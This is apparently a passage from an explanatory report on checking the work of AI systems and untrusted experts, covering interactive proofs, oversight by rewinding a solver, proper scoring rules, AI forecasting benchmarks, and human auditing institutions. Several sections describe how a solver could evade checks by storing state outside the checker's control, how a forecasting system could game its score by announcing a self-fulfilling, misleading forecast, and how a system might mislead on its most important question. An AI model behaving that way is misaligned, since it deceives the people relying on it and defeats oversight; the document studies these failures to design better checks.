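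Researchers trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. A version trained only to answer was right 99.8% of the time. When the model also learned from examples of successful proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but could prove only 60.3% of its answers. Adding intermediate steps to the examples raised the share of answers it could prove to 96.7%, and 98.6% of its answers were correct. Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

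Amit and colleagues also proposed rewarding a model whenever the checking program accepts its answer. They see the now widespread training of models on verifiable rewards as an implementation of this idea. But many of those rewards only compare the model's answer with a known one, so they don't help with questions whose answers nobody knows.

For many tasks, nobody can write a sound checking program, so *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trains the checker as well as the solver. It extends prover-verifier games, in which the solver sends a single message, by letting the checker ask questions. In a test on small networks, a checker too weak to do the task alone learned to tell matching pairs from different ones almost perfectly by questioning a stronger solver. It did not improve when the solver could send only one message.

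Hammond and Adam-Day also had GPT-4o-mini check short programs by questioning GPT-4o about them. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. A checker that could question GPT-4o was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. A later change to the training made the checker trained alone much more accurate, so part of that gain probably came from a weak baseline. A learned checker has no proof of soundness, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety.

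Shu and colleagues tested whether current AI agents can act as solvers when the checker is a fixed program. Their benchmark has 100 cases, each with a ten-minute limit. In 36 the agent submits a certificate, in 40 it has to get through an interactive proof, and in 24 it writes a proof for Lean, Dafny or another formal checker. These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Certificates (36) | Interactive proofs (40) | Formal checkers (24) | Total (100) |
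|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Many failures had little to do with mathematics. On the interactive proofs, GPT-5.6 Terra made mistakes with the protocol or its tools in 45% of runs. Practical advice, such as to record the checker's messages and leave time for the final submission, raised its score from 9 to 14. Telling it how each case was built and suggesting a strategy raised the score to 22.

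The totals depend partly on how Shu and colleagues chose the cases. They kept only those that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve when given the reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed. Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the scores measure how often agents can prove true claims. The evidence that a false claim would fail is a mathematical bound, which puts the chance of one passing an interactive proof below one in 8 million.

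### When the computation includes human judgment

In the last step of the sum example, the checker worked out *g*(10, 7) itself. This required an exact formula for *g* that also gives its values at numbers outside the original sum. Much AI work has no such formula. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract whose correctness depends on an expert's judgment of each passage. A lawyer can judge clause 10 or clause 11, but no clause exists at position 10.7.

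Theorists call a source of answers like this an *oracle*, something the checker can consult but can't see inside. Human experts and the web are both examples. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no interactive proof can handle every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers being right, the checker has to verify each one.

They avoid this obstacle by assuming that the computation is *robust*, so that its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 old repair reports for the city, judges whether each one describes corrosion, and uses the judgments to rank neighbourhoods. In the version of the method that uses cryptography, the check goes like this:

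1. The solver records all 10,000 judgments and sends the checker a short digital fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
2. It proves cryptographically that the recorded judgments lead to the ranking it reported.
3. The checker picks entries at random, the solver reveals them, and an engineer judges the same reports.

If the correct ranking would survive changes to any 10% of the judgments, a wrong ranking needs more than 1,000 false entries. Twenty random checks would miss all of them at most 12% of the time, and 66 checks less than 0.1% of the time. These probabilities would be the same for a million reports.

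Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography, but it makes the checker's own work grow with the number of judgments. For oracles that follow a suitable formula, their method needs only one query and no robustness. In principle, anyone can extend a database into such a formula, but the checker needs a trustworthy source for the formula's values between the entries. Computing such a value generally means reading the whole database.

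### Rewinding the solver

The fingerprint stops the solver from adjusting its record to suit the questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves this without cryptography, relying on the overseer's control of the computer that runs the solver. The checker saves the solver's state once the record is complete and restores that state before each question. The solver then has no memory of the other questions, so it can't tailor its replies to them.

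This method also assumes that the computation is robust. The checker reads the full description of the computation once. After that, its work for each new input depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is. The guarantee holds even against a solver with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the solver can store information anywhere that the checker doesn't rewind. An agent that can write files or send messages would have to work in a closed environment during questioning.

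Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small model that predicted the digit from six pixels and was right only 59.4% of the time. The computation ran it on as many as 67 million random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote of its answers. In a typical case, about 31% of the answers could change without affecting the result.

The checker needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every computation size, with at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. For the largest computations, checking took an eighth as long as running the computation directly, but the solver took about 60 times as long as a direct run. Those direct runs only looked up stored answers, so the solver's extra work would matter less if each answer came from a large model or a person.

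The test was also easy. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the vote was correct and fairly robust. They acknowledge that a checker could estimate a simple majority without a solver by sampling about as many answers itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, but they didn't test such a case.

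### How much AI work is robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few judgments means little. They suggest making results robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works against random mistakes, but it doesn't help when a single fault matters. Suppose five lawyers judge each of 1,000 clauses, and the contract fails if any clause is bad. If one clause is bad, changing three of the 5,000 judgments can turn the right verdict into a wrong one. The checker would have to verify nearly all of them to be confident of finding those three. Searching a program for one hidden backdoor has the same problem.

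Both methods also require someone to describe the computation, even if only the solver has the resources to run it. The city could write down how to turn judgments about 10,000 repair reports into a ranking. It has no such description for the broader question of what to do about its water mains. Chen and colleagues leave open whether anyone can design a protocol for tasks that people don't know how to do.

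## Turning advice into predictions that can be scored

Nobody can write down a full procedure for deciding what a city should do about its water mains, so no protocol can confirm the answer. But advice usually implies predictions, and even a checker who knows far less than the solver can wait and see whether they come true.

### From vague advice to three questions

A question *resolves* when someone can settle it by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. A checker can turn advice into such questions in five steps:

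1. Ask what people should observe if the advice is right but probably wouldn't observe if it is wrong.
2. Fix the date for settling the question.
3. Name the source that will settle it, which the solver must not control.
4. Write the rule for reading the source, including borderline cases and what happens if the question stops applying.
5. Record the solver's probability before anyone can know the outcome, much as scientists preregister studies.

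Suppose the pipe report says that the old mains are badly corroded and that replacing them would make the network much more reliable at a reasonable price. "Badly", "much" and "reasonable" would let the solver claim success after almost any outcome. The engineers ask for probabilities on these questions instead:

| Question | Date and source | Difficult cases | Solver's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
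| Have at least 6 of 10 pipe samples lost more than half their wall thickness to corrosion? | Laboratory report, 31 March 2027 | The city draws the sampling sites by lot | 85% |
| Does the first replacement contract cost $1.5 million per km or less? | Signed contract, 31 December 2027 | The price includes road repairs; no contract, no score | 70% |
| Do the new mains have at most 2 breaks in 2030? | Repair records, 31 January 2031 | Two digs for one leak count as one break; no score if the city keeps the old mains | 80% |

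The first question is useful because the rival explanation predicts a different answer. If pressure surges cause the breaks, the chance of finding so much corrosion might be only 20%. An engineer who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability that corrosion is the cause to 81% after a "yes" and lower it to 16% after a "no".

### Why honest probabilities score best

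If the contract comes in at $1.6 million per km, the solver wasn't necessarily wrong, because it had allowed a 30% chance of that. The checker therefore has to score many forecasts. The *Brier score* for each forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

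A solver that believes 70% can work out its expected score for each possible report:

- Reporting 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- Reporting 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report is honest, so honesty gives the best expected score. A formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property and can reward exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% but a better score, 0.30, from reporting 100%.

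Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The penalty is infinite if an event forecast at 0% occurs. Developers can cap the penalty when they train models with this score, but *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training forecasting agents, points out that the capped version is no longer exactly proper.

Even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster has nothing to gain beyond the score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a finding by Witkowski and colleagues that rewarding only the winner pushes forecasts toward extremes. A city that hires whichever adviser had the best score last year would create the same incentive.

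### How many questions it takes

If each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, a good adviser who always reports 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a mediocre one who always reports 50% has an expected score of 0.25. After 20 questions, the good adviser has only a 77% chance of being ahead. The checker needs about 165 questions for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If the mediocre adviser reports 60% instead, the checker needs about 660, because halving the gap between the two forecasts quadruples the number of questions required.

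These figures assume independent outcomes. Fifty questions about pipe breaks in the same cold winter provide much less information than fifty about unrelated events. The pipe report yields three questions, so most of the solver's record has to come from elsewhere.

### The option that nobody takes

The third question resolves only if the city replaces the mains. Even then, the answer won't settle the claim behind the advice, that replacement prevents 18 breaks a year, because the city won't see how many breaks the old mains would have had.

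Scoring only the option that someone chooses also gives forecasters a reason to steer the choice. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert, who believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, earns money by improving the forecast for whichever developer the manager hires. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, whose forecast was already right, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast from 60% to 70%.

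Othman and Sandholm formalized this problem in 2010. They proved that no scoring rule makes honest forecasts the best choice for a series of experts if the manager always takes the option with the best forecast. But suitable payments can make it worthwhile for a single expert to name the best option honestly.

Chen and colleagues restore honest incentives by leaving the decision partly to chance. The manager gives every option some probability, then divides the expert's score by the probability of the option that came up. Suppose the manager hires B with probability 95% and A with probability 5%. Scores for A then count 20 times as much, but arise only one time in 20. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the ordinary scores, the expected total is

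0.05 × *s*(A)/0.05 + 0.95 × *s*(B)/0.95 = *s*(A) + *s*(B).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by influencing them. Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about an option the manager never takes would always get the same score, so the score couldn't reward the honest one.

Choosing by lottery worsens the manager's decisions and increases the possible payments. In the example, a 5% chance of hiring A lowers the probability of finishing on time by half a percentage point. Cutting the chance to 1% reduces that loss to a tenth of a point but requires multiplying A's scores by 100, and the manager's maximum possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues also doubt that anyone would believe a manager who promised to hire the slower developer if the draw required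 it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy and then choosing without a lottery. For the city, the laboratory result could be such a proxy, because it arrives whatever the council decides.

A council might draw lots for smaller choices, though it wouldn't decide a $60 million question that way. If the city plans to replace all 40 km of mains over two years, it can draw lots to choose which half to replace first. In the year between the two replacements, the solver's forecast implies about 1 break on the 20 km of new mains and 10 on the 20 km of old ones. Both halves go through the same winter, so the old half shows roughly what would have happened to the new half without replacement.

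Without such a draw, even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now running tests in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what would have happened.

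### Forecasts that change the outcome

Advice is supposed to influence events, but scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if they think a run is likely, so the forecast *p* changes the actual probability, which is

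*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

If the system announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run on the bank, the actual probability will match its forecast. An honest system could announce 10%, which would keep readers fairly calm and give it an expected Brier score of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 (lower is better). But if it announces 100%, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and its expected score is only 0.054. The system therefore scores best by announcing 100%, even though that forecast is inaccurate and makes a run far more likely.

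Such cases are not rare. In 948 random examples with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues compared the best-scoring forecast with the probabilities that would result from making it. The two differed by an average of 0.10, and by more than 0.138 in a quarter of the examples. For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can make this error as small as one likes, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. But those rules penalize mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes.

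Developers can also change the training by repeatedly adjusting the system toward the outcomes that followed its last forecast, without crediting it for influencing them. The system then settles on a forecast that makes itself true, which in the bank example would be 10% or 90%, depending on where the training started. That forecast would be accurate, but it might not be the one people prefer. For questions the city asks only to build up a record, it would be simpler to keep the forecasts sealed until the questions are resolved.

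### When the outcome is years away

The city won't know the answer to its third question until 2031. In the meantime, it can look at short-term indicators such as the laboratory result. To see how much an indicator matters, the engineers can ask the solver for the 2030 forecast twice, once assuming heavy corrosion and once assuming little. If the two forecasts are 80% and 78%, the laboratory result will be almost no help in predicting the 2030 outcome.

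Early results can at least help rank forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts, and publishes preliminary rankings about 10 days after a system enters and main rankings after 50 days. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the preliminary rankings appear stable. However, they use a kind of question that also makes up part of the main ranking, so this is a much easier test of early results than judging a 50-year pipe from a corrosion sample.

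*Consistency checks* need no outcome at all. Suppose the solver says in one session that corrosion is the main cause of the breaks with 90% probability, and in another that pressure surges are, with 30%. Both can't be the main cause, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. Lowering the forecasts to 80% and 20% would improve the combined Brier score whatever the truth turned out to be:

| Main cause | Score for 90% and 30% | Score for 80% and 20% |
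|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Surges | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Something else | 0.90 | 0.68 |

*Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) found that models with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. But consistency is easy to fake. A solver that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite passes the simplest checks but provides no information.

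*Peer prediction* scores a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) applies the idea to a market, using the forecast of a better-informed reference forecaster in place of the missing outcome. The paper derives limits on how much anyone could gain by misreporting. These theoretical results apply to forecasters who each know something different. Five copies of one model may all make the same mistake about corrosion and score well because they agree, just as the model graders in Han and Kim's study agreed more without becoming more accurate.

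### How well AI systems forecast

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. The fairest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. In spring 2026, 173 automated forecasters answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The automated forecasters couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

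Metaculus combined the ten best systems into one team and compared it with the professionals as a team, on a scale where 0 means equal performance and negative numbers mean that the AI team did worse:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
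| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither gap in 2026 is statistically significant. Given the spread of scores in spring, it would take about 800 questions for a 1.25-point gap to be significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the four best individual forecasters that summer were still people. It also reports that a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are weak.

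ForecastBench supports the same conclusion, but its results are harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found several systems statistically tied with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that comparing systems with old forecasts is not the same as having them compete with people who are forecasting now. Good Judgment has an interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

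Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price, and that none had clearly beaten it. An entrant could therefore have matched the leaders on those questions by copying the price, so the Metaculus result is stronger evidence of skill.

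Tests on past events are less trustworthy because the answers may have leaked into a system's training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* rejects earlier claims of superhuman forecasting partly for this reason.

### Training on what happened

Resolved questions can also serve as training data. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a model using different proper scoring rules as rewards, then tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a better Brier score than the original and gave probabilities that matched actual frequencies more closely. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions for eight days in a row, and their accuracy on 500 test questions generally rose.

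The gains are often modest. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Turtel and colleagues that improved Brier scores by 5–10%, and warns that long training can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) adds that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. If an event with a 30% chance occurs, the reward favours reasoning that made it look certain.

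### Predicting the results of experiments

AI research is an unusually good place to test advice because many experiments finish within days, and researchers can try both options and compare the results.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance until they trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs. It then picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs in language research, the system got 64.4% right and the majority vote of five experts got 48.9% right, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished ideas, which can't have leaked into the training data, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

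More recent models can also estimate the size of an effect. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the result and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score from the code and a description of the change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the size of the effect. It underestimated large effects, predicting on average about 60% of the actual difference in score. By the paper's estimate, choosing the idea that this model ranks highest would yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

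Models predict experimental results better when they are given past results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave a model records of earlier experiments from the same project. The correlation between its predicted and actual rankings of new experiments rose from 0.51 to 0.77, averaged over five projects. In a separate test, records from other projects raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. In one project, asking the model to reason harder raised it only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records raised it to 0.89. A checker who keeps an adviser's resolved forecasts can therefore use them to improve later advice as well as to score it.

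### How far a good record carries

A forecaster's record on one kind of question is a poor guide to its performance on another, even within a single field. In Bansal and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another. Alexander reports that forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of Alexander's examples, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. One such miss proves little, but repeated underestimates suggest that skill at forecasting elections and sales doesn't carry over to forecasting AI progress.

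High-stakes advice often concerns rare events, for which a track record is least informative. Suppose an adviser puts the yearly chance of a disastrous flood from a burst main at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%. Telling this adviser from an accurate one by Brier score would take about 3,800 questions about events that rare. A system may also neglect advice that nobody scores, or answer differently when more depends on the answer. If it averages 0.15 over 500 questions and then scores 0.9 by misleading the city on the most important one, its average rises only to 0.1515.

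## How human institutions check experts they do not trust

A solver or human consultant with a good record can still mislead the city on its most important question. Customers, regulators, journals and courts have long relied on experts whose work they can't fully judge, and researchers have field-tested some of the safeguards these groups use.

### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

Economists call such services *credence goods*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with goods like wine, whose quality the buyer discovers by drinking it. After a car repair, the customer learns only whether the car runs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways in which the customer can lose:

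- *Undertreatment*: the mechanic does too little, and the fault remains.
- *Overtreatment*: the mechanic replaces the engine when an adjustment would have been enough.
- *Overcharging*: the mechanic makes the adjustment but bills for a new engine.

Car owners are commonly advised to ask a mechanic for the replaced part. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, provided the customer can tell that it came from the right car. Only someone who can recognize a worn-out part can tell from it that the replacement was necessary.

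The right prices can remove the reason to cheat. Suppose a new gasket costs the mechanic $100 to fit and a new cooler costs $500. If customers can verify which part the mechanic fitted, prices of $180 and $580 give the same $80 profit on both jobs, so the mechanic gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. If customers can't verify the part but the mechanic is liable for repairs that don't work, charging one price for both jobs gives the mechanic a reason to fit the gasket whenever it is enough and no reason to lie about it. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, either arrangement keeps experts honest if customers are alike and have the repair done at the shop that diagnosed the problem.

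Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, report that liability greatly improved the results in a laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues ran, while letting buyers verify the service made little difference. Verification likely did little because equal profits only make a seller indifferent between honesty and cheating, so a little spite toward the customer is enough to make the seller cheat.

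Liability is harder to impose outside the laboratory. Some illnesses have no reliable cure, so a failed treatment doesn't prove that the doctor did too little. A car may break down months after a repair for an unrelated reason, and a long guarantee gives the owner less reason to look after the car.

### Separate diagnosis and second opinions

Another remedy is to have one expert diagnose the problem and another fix it, as when a doctor prescribes drugs and a pharmacist sells them. The first expert then earns nothing from unnecessary treatment. In a laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, this separation cut overtreatment by 26% but raised undertreatment by 19%, and the overall efficiency gain was small and not statistically significant. Separation also wastes work when the diagnosis is most of the job, as it often is with car repairs.

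Merely mentioning a second opinion does little to deter dentists from recommending unnecessary treatment. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 50 of them (28%) recommended some. Dentists with shorter waiting times did so more often, which suggests that some were filling empty appointments, though others may have made honest mistakes. In some visits, the patient said he had posted his X-ray on a website and was waiting for other dentists' advice. Of the dentists who heard this, 27% recommended treatment, compared with 29% of those who didn't.

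In *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021), undercover customers took computers with broken memory modules to 103 German repair shops. Some customers said another shop had already diagnosed a hardware fault. The shops repaired 74% of these customers' computers and 76% of the others. Successful repairs cost an average of €228 for customers who mentioned the earlier diagnosis and €189 for those who didn't. The shops may have assumed that someone on a second visit would accept any offer, or that a customer repeating a wrong diagnosis knew little about computers.

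Both experiments tested whether the prospect or mention of another opinion makes an expert behave better. Comparing two opinions can still help the customer. If each dentist independently had a 28% chance of recommending unnecessary treatment, two dentists would both recommend it only about 8% of the time.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best test of a full set of remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly measuring the pollution at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

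Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements.
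3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even a 20% chance of re-checking each reading can deter fabrication, because an auditor who invents ten readings has only an 11% chance that none of them will be re-checked (0.8¹⁰).

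The researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. This let them compare reported and measured pollution in both groups:

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to re-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors placed 73% of their readings for soot and other airborne particles just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but re-checks found only 19% in that range. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

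Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the latter group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants faced the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, which the regulator reserved for extreme violations.

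The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. But the changes also depend on one another. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, and without re-checks a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. The changes also relied on the colleges, which could measure the same pollution again and had no stake in the result.

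### Fixing the test before the result is known

Experts can mislead readers with accurate measurements if they choose which ones to report after seeing the results. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. With *preregistration*, researchers put their hypothesis and their plan for testing it on record before they know the results, so readers can tell whether they reported the test they promised.

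*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in a public database before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

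Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of these trials might have claimed success, close to the rate among the earlier trials.

Other explanations are possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Tougher comparisons are not the reason, since about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo.

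The type of outcome changed as well. More than half of the earlier trials measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or narrowed arteries, compared with about 4 of the 25 later ones. But the share of trials finding a benefit fell just as steeply when those trials are excluded. Based on Kaplan and Irvin's list, roughly 7 of the 14 earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

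Funding for 18 of these 25 trials had also started before 2000, when the database opened, so the researchers could not have registered their outcomes before the work began. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change. Registration probably contributed, but nobody can tell from these trials how much.

Preregistration alone doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a study because it found nothing. A *Registered Report* prevents this by moving the journal's decision to before the data exist:

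1. The researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the journal decides whether to accept it.
3. The researchers carry out the study.
4. The reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan. *Registered Reports Guidelines* asks them to confirm that the hypotheses are unchanged, that the researchers followed the approved procedure and that any added analyses are justified.
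5. The journal publishes the paper whether or not the results support the hypothesis.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. They consider it plausible that the Registered Reports format reduced selective publication and false positives.

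However, the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Early on, journals used the format to repeat well-known experiments, as in the 15 articles of the special issue *Registered Reports*, and researchers may be more likely to repeat a finding they doubt. Even so, a 96% rate of positive results is hard to believe. If studies detect a real effect 80% of the time, a field would get positive results only 80% of the time even if all its hypotheses were true.

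### Ledgers, rerun analyses and opposing experts

Double-entry bookkeeping makes an organization's accounts checkable by recording every transaction twice. When a city pays a contractor $1.5 million for new pipes, its bookkeeper adds that amount to the value of the pipes and subtracts it from the cash. If someone types $1.4 million in one of the entries, the totals no longer match, and a clerk who knows nothing about pipes can see that something is wrong. A false invoice entered correctly in both places would still balance, so auditors compare the ledger with records the bookkeeper doesn't control, such as bank statements, and may inspect the pipes.

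Some journals ask researchers for their data and code so that others can rerun the analysis. Reruns often fail. Researchers who tried to rerun the analyses in 62 psychology articles found both data and code for 36, could run the code for 31 and reproduced the main results of 21. A journal that reruns the code before publication can have the authors fix such problems while they still have a reason to. But as with the script behind the pipe report, a successful rerun doesn't show that the data or the analysis is sound.

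Courts rely on opposing experts to check each other. Each side hires its own expert, who looks for mistakes in the other expert's report. A judge who could not have found a mistake may still understand it once someone points it out. In American federal courts, experts hired to testify must usually disclose their reasons, the data they considered, their fees and the recent cases in which they testified, which gives the other side material for cross-examination.

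The weakness is that each side can keep looking until it finds an expert who agrees with it, much as Gujarat's factories could look for a lenient auditor. Judges can appoint their own expert, which removes that choice but puts more weight on one person's opinion. If both sides' experts learned the same mistaken method, neither is likely to challenge it.

### What audits and numbers can displace

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that audits often make organizations easier to audit without making them better. Auditors can't inspect everything an organization does, so they inspect its system of controls. The organization responds by producing procedures, records and targets for them to look at. A hospital could have a complete file on how it handles complaints and still treat its patients badly. Power also doubts that anyone knows how well most audits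 work, since success is usually invisible and people often respond to a failure by demanding more auditing.

Gujarat's old system fits this description well. Factories filed reports that the regulator considered unreliable and reviewed mainly as a formality. But the reform shows that an audit can change more than paperwork. The reform tied auditors' pay to measurements of what came out of chimneys and drains, and the regulator could act on the results. Power's criticism applies most strongly where nobody can measure the outcome directly, which is also where people most need an expert.

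The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials usually adopt strict numerical rules under outside pressure, when people no longer accept their judgment. British actuaries in the 19th century had enough standing to tell Parliament that no formula could replace an experienced actuary. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defenses, was more vulnerable to outside pressure. When railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps defended them with increasingly standardized calculations of costs and benefits.

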